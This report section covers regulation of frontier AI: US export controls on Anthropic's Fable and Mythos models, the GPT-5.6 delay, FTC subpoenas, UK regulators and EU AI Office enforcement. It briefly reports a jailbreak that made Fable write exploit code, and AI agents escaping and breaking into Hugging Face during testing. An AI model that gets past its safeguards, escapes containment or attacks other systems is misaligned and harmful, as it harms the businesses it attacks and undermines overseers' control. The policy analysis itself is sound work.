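The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

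BIS can move faster against a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction and takes effect without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Anthropic case as the first known use of export law against a particular frontier model.

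Part of AI safety fits well with the Bureau of Industry and Security's older job of keeping dangerous technology away from hostile states. For example, a foreign intelligence service would value a model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

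Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. A couple of weeks before the June letter, officials had threatened it with export controls. The White House said they had learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the company had withdrawn that access without needing the threat.

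Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At 5:21 the next afternoon Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

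Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, but officials told Anthropic that the jailbreak was the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. The person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The jailbreak had led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could do it. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter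 supporting its position, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, including their foreign staff, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it too. Fable had the stronger safeguards but stayed offline, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

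By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, lend it technical staff during testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

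### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cyber policy and science asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group. They did so because of its "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

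OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, reportedly with about 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). The company said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The testing centre then examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official denied any approval: "No such permission is required or granted."

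That was formally correct, since Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route (S&P Global (2026)). OpenAI had good reason to treat the request it received as an instruction, because a competitor had just lost its main product for refusing, or seeming to refuse, a request from the same officials.

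The GPT-5.6 delay suggests that officials were worried about what such models could do, since they were willing to hold back OpenAI's model as well as Anthropic's. Some observers suspected that the Anthropic order was a punishment, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it. Officials did treat the two companies differently, but two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from Anthropic's slower cooperation and how much from old grudges.

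### Whether testing shaped the decisions

Kessler told the committee the order against Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the testing centre's job. But Transformer reported that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

Anthropic also says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the reason for the order was a weakness in safeguards that the government's own specialists considered strong. The centre has published nothing that confirms or contradicts Anthropic's account.

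The best defence of Lutnick's decision is that he had little time. A credible company had reported a weakness in a model that could do serious damage, and waiting for a full evaluation might have given attackers several days to use it. He could also easily undo the order if it was a mistake. But the same reasoning would apply to any model with similar abilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on those models.

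On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain this difference. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which technical tests supported the order, who took part in them, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

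Technical work had more influence on how the restrictions ended. Anthropic's engineers met officials from 15 June and built a filter against the specific technique. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, so the filter alone may not have been enough. GPT-5.6 is a better example of testing before a decision, because OpenAI waited for the tests. Outsiders don't know what the tests found, or whether a worse result would have delayed the model longer.

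### The limits of an export law

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, both awkward. One was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military uses he had in mind. The other was a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

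It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers, and access to it. Export law most clearly covers the weights, the billions of numbers that someone would need to run their own copy, but ordinary users never receive them. It arguably covers some answers, if they contain information needed to build a controlled item such as a cyber weapon. Whether it covers access in general is much less certain. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

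The government could reply that someone who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing because programmers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and BIS does not treat showing a foreigner that version as a deemed export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

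Even a lawful order would leave large gaps, because export rules depend on who receives the technology, and an American criminal does not need a licence. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, Fable would have stayed available to every American, with the same weakness in its safeguards.

Loss of control is even further from what the law covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, no foreign customer was involved. Export law could keep a company's foreign employees away from a dangerous model, but this would not make the model behave better. Rozenshtein points out that it could also exclude researchers the company needs to fix the problem. The law is also little use against models developed abroad. Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that reproduced the Fable exploit, comes from a Chinese company.

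BIS can partly get around these limits by bargaining. Anthropic's promises about testing and jailbreak reports cover more than foreign access, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the end of the licence requirement to those promises. But the promises are not rules and don't bind other developers.

### The Federal Trade Commission

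The FTC enforces a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. These definitions can apply to almost any product, so the commission could take up AI without asking Congress for new powers.

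In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, enforced age limits and made money from keeping people engaged. The FTC can demand such answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Emotional harm to children is outside AI safety as this report defines it, but it is close to what the FTC already does. The commission took it up under an administration that was otherwise removing restrictions on AI.

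Three months later the FTC dropped a restriction of its own. It had accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of helping subscribers deceive the public, because the tool could produce detailed product reviews containing facts the user had never supplied. In December 2024, under President Biden, the FTC finalized an order that barred Rytr from selling a service for writing reviews. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told the commission to review earlier orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, saying that it burdened innovation and that the original complaint had not met the law's requirements.

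The second reason was a genuine objection. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman in 2025, had voted against the Rytr case as a commissioner in 2024. He objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because some customers might misuse it. The change of policy gave him a majority for that view and a reason to reopen the case. The order lasted about a year, whereas FTC orders commonly run for 20 years.

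Ferguson's argument matters for AI safety because nearly all dangerous misuse involves a general tool with many lawful uses. A commission that won't hold a developer responsible for customers' fake reviews would find it harder to justify holding the same developer responsible for a customer's cyber-attack.

### The investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026, the day after AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

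On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*, and asked for documents about the companies' safety incidents, marketing and privacy policies. A source told Axios that the commission also planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other organisations later. In mid-October the FTC was still gathering evidence and had not said whether it had found any violation.

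The subpoenas let the FTC demand records from a company that would prefer not to share them, which the testing centre cannot do. The commission could learn how OpenAI's agents escaped and who knew about the risk. Judging whether the company's precautions were adequate is harder, and consumer protection lawyers are unlikely to have the skills for it. The testing centre's staff could help if the FTC asked.

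The law covers some of these incidents better than others. A company that advertised its agents as safely contained when it knew they had escaped could face a fairly ordinary deception case. A case over an agent's break-in at another business would be less familiar, because the victim may never have been the developer's customer. The law is also poorly suited to a small chance of catastrophe, because it covers harm that a practice causes or is "likely" to cause.

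Deception law could nevertheless give the White House accord some legal force. The FTC has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deceptive, even when no law required the company to make them. It might treat a broken public promise to hire an auditor or control AI agents the same way, if customers relied on it. Companies would then have a reason to word their promises cautiously.

The FTC's leaders decide whether to bring such a case. Ferguson also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, and Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. A finding against OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be good evidence that the FTC can put safety before the administration's wish to stay ahead in AI. States can enforce their own consumer protection laws without the federal government. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in October, according to Engadget's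 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### The price of speed

The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release. The FTC had taken months to issue its first subpoenas, and a court case could take years. Both agencies were using existing powers, so a power isn't quick just because it already exists. An "is informed" letter is quick because it lets officials skip steps that might show they are wrong, such as publishing a standard, consulting other departments and letting the company respond. Kessler confirmed that this order had no interagency review and said it needed none.

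Skipping those steps is reasonable in an emergency, but it makes the next decision hard to predict. A developer could not tell from Lutnick's letter how good at hacking a model has to be, or how easy its safeguards have to be to bypass, before BIS intervenes. The decision also hurt defenders, since companies had been using the models to find and repair their own weaknesses.

The same discretion allows officials to do nothing. As of July, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

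Quick reversals are useful when a decision was wrong, but they also let safety measures disappear once the officials who wanted them lose interest, as the Rytr order did when the FTC's leadership changed. Mayer Brown suggests a more durable course for BIS, which is to identify dangerous technical abilities and publish a control that covers every developer. Republican Keith Self asked Kessler in July whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

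## British regulators told to cover AI and to promote growth

American agencies applied their existing powers to AI case by case, but Britain made this its general policy. On 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that left the regulation of AI to existing regulators. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They include Ofcom, which regulates communications, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the medicines regulator. Ministers have since pressed many of these regulators to do more for economic growth.

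### Five principles without a law

The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply to AI. Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. Each regulator would work out what the principles meant in its own field and publish guidance.

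Ministers proposed no new law and no new regulator. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) quotes their warning that rushing to regulate AI "would risk stifling innovation". They also declined to put one existing regulator in charge of the others, according to JD Supra's *The UK’s approach to AI*. Official opinion already leaned this way in 2020, when a review covered in ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* concluded that all regulators should adapt to AI in their own sectors.

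The white paper did not change any regulator's legal duties. Regulators could legally ignore the five principles, and they could lose in court if they tried to enforce them beyond their existing powers. The government said it might later legislate to make regulators consider the principles, according to the law firm Wiggin, but it never did.

In February 2024 ministers set conditions for imposing binding rules on developers of the most capable models, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a law. Under the conditions, reproduced by Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, ministers would have to find that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that a targeted measure would help, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to doubt that every developer would keep its voluntary promises.

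### The plans of 2024

That February, ministers also asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and set aside £10 million to improve the regulators' skills and tools. Split equally among 13 regulators, that would have been about £770,000 each. The same announcement gave nearly £90 million to AI research, mostly for new research hubs. The £10 million was a tenth of the AI Security Institute's initial funding.

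The plans largely described work already under way. Ofcom focused on synthetic media such as deepfakes, systems that choose what each user sees, and network security. The ICO argued that the five principles closely matched those of data protection law, which it already enforced. The medicines regulator planned a supervised trial scheme for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, and intended to move many such devices into a higher risk class.

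This was reasonable for AI with a definite use. A model that reads X-rays is a medical device, and the people who regulate medical devices know what can go wrong with one. But a general-purpose model has no sector until someone uses it. It may be able to help an attacker break into computers whether a bank or a hospital has bought it, and neither a financial regulator nor a medical one is responsible for that ability.

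The leading regulators told the House of Commons science committee in 2024 that they were well placed to handle AI in their own sectors. That answer was probably sincere, but a regulator that admits to a gap may be given extra work without extra money, or may lose responsibility for AI to a new body. The committee welcomed a government promise to analyse where regulators lacked powers, but considered £10 million clearly too little. In February 2026 its chair, Onwurah, was still raising the gap analysis, which MPs had first requested in 2023.

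By then regulators were speaking more openly about their budgets. Mary-Ann Stephenson chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. She told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the commission's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small increase expected in the coming year. This was a real-terms cut of 35 per cent over ten years, according to the committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). In 2012, £17.1 million was the minimum the commission needed to carry out its legal functions, and Parliament has since given it more functions.

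She also pointed out that the gaps vary between sectors. Healthcare has strong regulators that hers can work with, while the benefits system has much less oversight. The tax authority had used travel data to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 per cent of the cases it identified, the person had not left permanently. She said police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and the government was only now looking into regulating it.

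None of this concerns AI safety in the sense of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Under the 2023 approach, the regulators took up the parts of AI that resembled their existing work, such as privacy and discrimination, and none of them had existing work that resembled the most severe risks.

### The duty to promote growth

Unlike the five principles, the growth duty is set out in statute. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider the importance of acting only when needed and in proportion to the problem. The duty took effect in 2017 for many regulators, and in 2024 ministers extended it to Ofcom and the energy and water regulators.

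"Have regard to" is a fairly weak legal phrase. A regulator must consider growth and be able to show that it did, but may still decide that something else matters more. The official guidance says that regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections. A company that objects to a new safety rule can still argue in court that Ofcom failed to consider growth, whereas failing to consider the white paper's principles is not by itself grounds for taking Ofcom to court.

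Ministers put more pressure on regulators than the statute did. In December 2024 Keir Starmer's Labour government wrote to the main regulators asking for proposals to promote growth. On 21 January 2025 it replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, reportedly because ministers thought the authority was not doing enough for growth. His interim successor was Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. The authority was then investigating the cloud computing market, where Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers.

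Six weeks later the authority ended its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It had decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so the authority had no power to review the deal. The decision may well have been correct. The inquiry had been running for more than a year before Bokkerink left, and the authority's panels and staff, not its chair, make most such decisions. His removal may have had a larger effect on other regulators, though that effect is harder to trace. Their chairs had just seen that ministers could remove a chair whose growth proposals disappointed them, and no minister had removed one for neglecting the five AI principles.

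In March 2025 the government also promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by a quarter before the end of the Parliament. The cost of filling in a form is much easier to estimate than the harm the form prevents, so the target rewards what is easier to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this kind of reward can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

When the Joint Committee asked William Malcolm, an ICO director, how his office would balance growth and protection, he said the two "do not need to be in tension". The ICO runs a scheme in which companies try out products under its supervision, and a service that answers start-ups' questions quickly. Advice given while engineers are still designing a product can serve both goals, because building privacy in costs less than adding it later. But in his answer, he did not say what the ICO would do with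 a profitable product whose flaws early advice could not fix.

### Ofcom and Grok

Ofcom is the best equipped of these regulators for AI. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the committee that Ofcom employs around 100 technology experts, about 60 of whom specialise in AI and machine learning. Ofcom also enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks, search engines and pornography sites to protect users from illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

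In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images of real women and children that users had made with Grok. One question was whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy. Ofcom opened the case even though the growth duty was in force and the investigation might have discouraged investment or annoyed Washington, since X is an American company and Grok is one of the best-known AI products.

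This is good evidence that Ofcom will act against a powerful AI company. It is weaker evidence that Ofcom would put safety before growth against ministers' wishes, because ministers wanted the investigation. The images were also an obvious scandal, and the Act set out what Ofcom should do about illegal content. Ofcom would have none of these advantages if it were warned that a popular model might one day escape its developer's control.

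The case also exposed a gap in the Act. Ofcom could investigate X because users share content with one another there. A chatbot that only interacts with one person and does not search the web falls outside the Act, even if it produces the same image. Parliament had drafted the law around the services that existed at the time. Breeze called such chatbots and image generators "edge cases" that fall at or beyond the boundary of a regulator's remit.

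Ministers used a crime and policing bill to ask Parliament for the power to bring chatbots the Act didn't cover within its scope. Narayan, the AI minister, defended this as a quick repair of a specific gap in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The repair was fairly quick by the standards of legislation, but it came after the harm, and the next product might fall outside the Act for a different reason.

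Ofcom has continued to impose costs on companies. In November 2026, following changes in the Crime and Policing Act, it proposed that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report. It was also writing to more than 1,000 services about their obligations and investigating two suspected of failing to detect known images, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The growth duty evidently does not stop a regulator from imposing such costs when its safety duties are specific and the public supports action on the issue.

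The competition authority took a milder approach that month when Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in Britain. It reminded companies that consumer law applies to AI agents, said Meta had amended its user terms to make them fairer, and promised to keep watching. Consumer law covers a company's contract with its users, but the authority had no general power to test whether the agent was safe to release.

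### Sector expertise or a single regulator

Narayan defended the existing arrangement. He told the committee that data protection, equality and criminal law apply whether someone uses AI or an older statistical method, and that regulators do better with a particular harm than with AI in general. He compared AI to the internet, which Britain also regulates by use. For the most capable models, the government relies on the AI Security Institute to test them before release and on regulators to enforce the law afterwards.

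Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) also argue in *AI & Human Rights* that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to judge how AI works in healthcare or legal services. It would have to recruit from the same small pool as Ofcom. It would not end disputes over boundaries, since a therapy chatbot, for example, would still concern both the health regulators and the AI regulator. Breeze said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

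Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, preferred to compare AI with medicines. She said medicines also create jobs and do enormous good, but no developed country would leave them to general laws on privacy and human rights. She asked the three regulators whether any of them could approve or block a new AI product before its release, and none could. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said the ICO had "no veto as such".

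Sector regulators are better placed to find dangers that arise when a system is used than dangers that arise earlier. A regulator who knows employment is well placed to find discrimination in hiring, because it arises when an employer uses a system. But a dangerous ability to write cyber-attacks arises in training, before the model has any customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in a test inside the company, and no sector regulator had a product to inspect. Narayan's two-part system covers such dangers only as far as developers give the institute access, because the enforcement half generally begins after release.

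His title when he gave this evidence in February, Minister for AI Opportunities, illustrated the pressures on the system. He told the committee that he was less interested in trade-offs between adoption and safety than in how far the two overlap. He also welcomed a shift in international debate away from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards harms people experience now. The Hugging Face attack five months later made loss of control seem much less abstract.

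### The call for an AI bill

The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after more than a year of work. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It objected that developers can pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems, which are often smaller and less able to find a fault. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the ICO had told the committee that the difficulties AI raises for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", but the committee was not persuaded.

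The committee recommended an AI bill that would sort systems by risk and require approval before the release of any with a high risk of harming human rights. Developers would have to look for risks in advance, and their duties would depend on their role. An independent regulator would enforce the rules and could take systems off the market. In the announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

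Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. But the committee also recommends prohibiting the development of very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. The committee left the exact list of prohibitions to a public consultation. Someone would have to decide during training whether a model was too powerful, and the report does not draft a legal test for that decision.

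A new regulator could face the same pressure as the existing ones. Ministers can extend the growth duty to other regulators by order, as they did with Ofcom, and they would probably choose the new body's chair. The committee's plan would protect the new regulator mainly by giving it specific duties and the power to refuse approval, which seem to have helped Ofcom deal with illegal content.

Narayan's tone had changed by 23 September, when he wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. Narayan (2026) added that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not promise a law.

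The government's formal response was due on 14 November and came out late. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the government made no commitment to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body and said it would keep the existing framework under review. Sobel had already accused ministers of lacking urgency. He argued that if they wait to see how such a fast-moving industry develops, they will notice the risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

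The response also did not settle whether the conditions the government set in February 2024 had been met. The committee's evidence is most relevant to the last condition, the adequacy of existing powers, because no regulator can test a model before release or stop the release if the results are bad. Anthropic's decision in September to withhold a model from the institute weakens one reply ministers could make, that voluntary testing makes such powers unnecessary.

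On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the department responsible for growth, argued for AI legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee argues that the country will not adopt AI widely unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It wants a regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee bases its case for legislation on the same link between trust and adoption that ministers had used to justify voluntary testing.

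## The European Union's AI Office and standards bodies

The British committees asked for a regulator that could take a dangerous model off the market. The European Union has had one since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office began enforcing the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can demand their records, test their models, fine them and tell them to withdraw a model. The office also has to help Europe build and adopt AI.

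### An office with two jobs

The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, the Commission's directorate for digital policy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. The Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit deal with the AI Act, while the other four mostly promote AI. One funds research, and another encourages businesses to adopt AI and helps set up shared computing centres. The remaining two work on uses such as cancer diagnosis and weather modelling, some of which EUbusiness describes.

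A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in compliance and 38 in safety, so about half worked on the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had a similar dual mandate, fewer than one in five employees worked on regulation.

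Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement, and she wanted them to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. Britain's institute has more technical staff than that, though it does no enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

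Promoting AI receives much more money than enforcement does. The Commission announced about €1 billion for its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which encourages companies, especially small ones, to use AI. The 72 enforcement staff would cost less than €15 million a year even at €200,000 each. The comparison is rough, because most of the €1 billion goes to companies and researchers outside the office.

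The conflict between promoting AI and regulating it is milder at the AI Office than the conflict at the Minerals Management Service was, because the office mostly promotes European companies, while the most capable models it regulates are mostly American. Carrigan found it most harmful for an agency to support and restrain the same companies, which the AI Office has to do mainly with a few European developers, such as France's Mistral. The conflict is sharper over customers, because if the Commission withdrew a popular American model from the market, it would hurt the European businesses it had encouraged to adopt AI.

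### From a letter to a recall

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

Article 93 then lets the Commission tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The legal term is "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

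A developer can also offer to fix a problem, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The US Commerce Department could have used such a power to hold Anthropic to its promises over Fable.

The rules cover the goals this report counts as AI safety. They require developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and can ask it to demand information from a developer. The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports its testing, but his job also covers innovation and adoption.

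Articles 91 and 93 give these powers to the Commission as a whole, and the AI Office itself can only open a dialogue before the Commission uses them. The Commission, which also runs Europe's trade and industrial policy, therefore decides whether to restrict a model. The commissioners of Japan's nuclear authority, by contrast, decide on restrictions themselves.

### The first four months

The rules had applied to developers since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish violations and held informal compliance talks instead. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, describes this supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission planned to continue the talks after August 2026, and called them its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers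 related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

Three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers how they secured their models, whether outside experts tested them, and how they monitored the models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

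The second set was easier to prepare, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. The questions about security were harder and more relevant to safety. The office sent both sets at the same time, so it did not put off the harder questions.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

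The office then turned to that summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article. On 9 November Virkkunen said the office had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe.

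She told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, which a duty to report can't fix.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

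### Whether the Act covers a test

The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research and development. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead negotiations on it, argue that the Act leaves Europeans unprotected during testing because it does not cover that phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions.

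The Commission has a reasonable argument. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use. A company whose agents escape during a test may have assessed that risk badly, whether or not the test was exempt. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible case similarly. But the argument is new, and the companies could challenge it in the EU's courts. It is also harder to make if none of the damage reached Europe, which may be why the Commission asked where the incidents happened.

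The Commission also depends on American cooperation. After the US imposed export controls on Mythos, the EU took months to get access for testing. An anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again and that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe relies on their technology.

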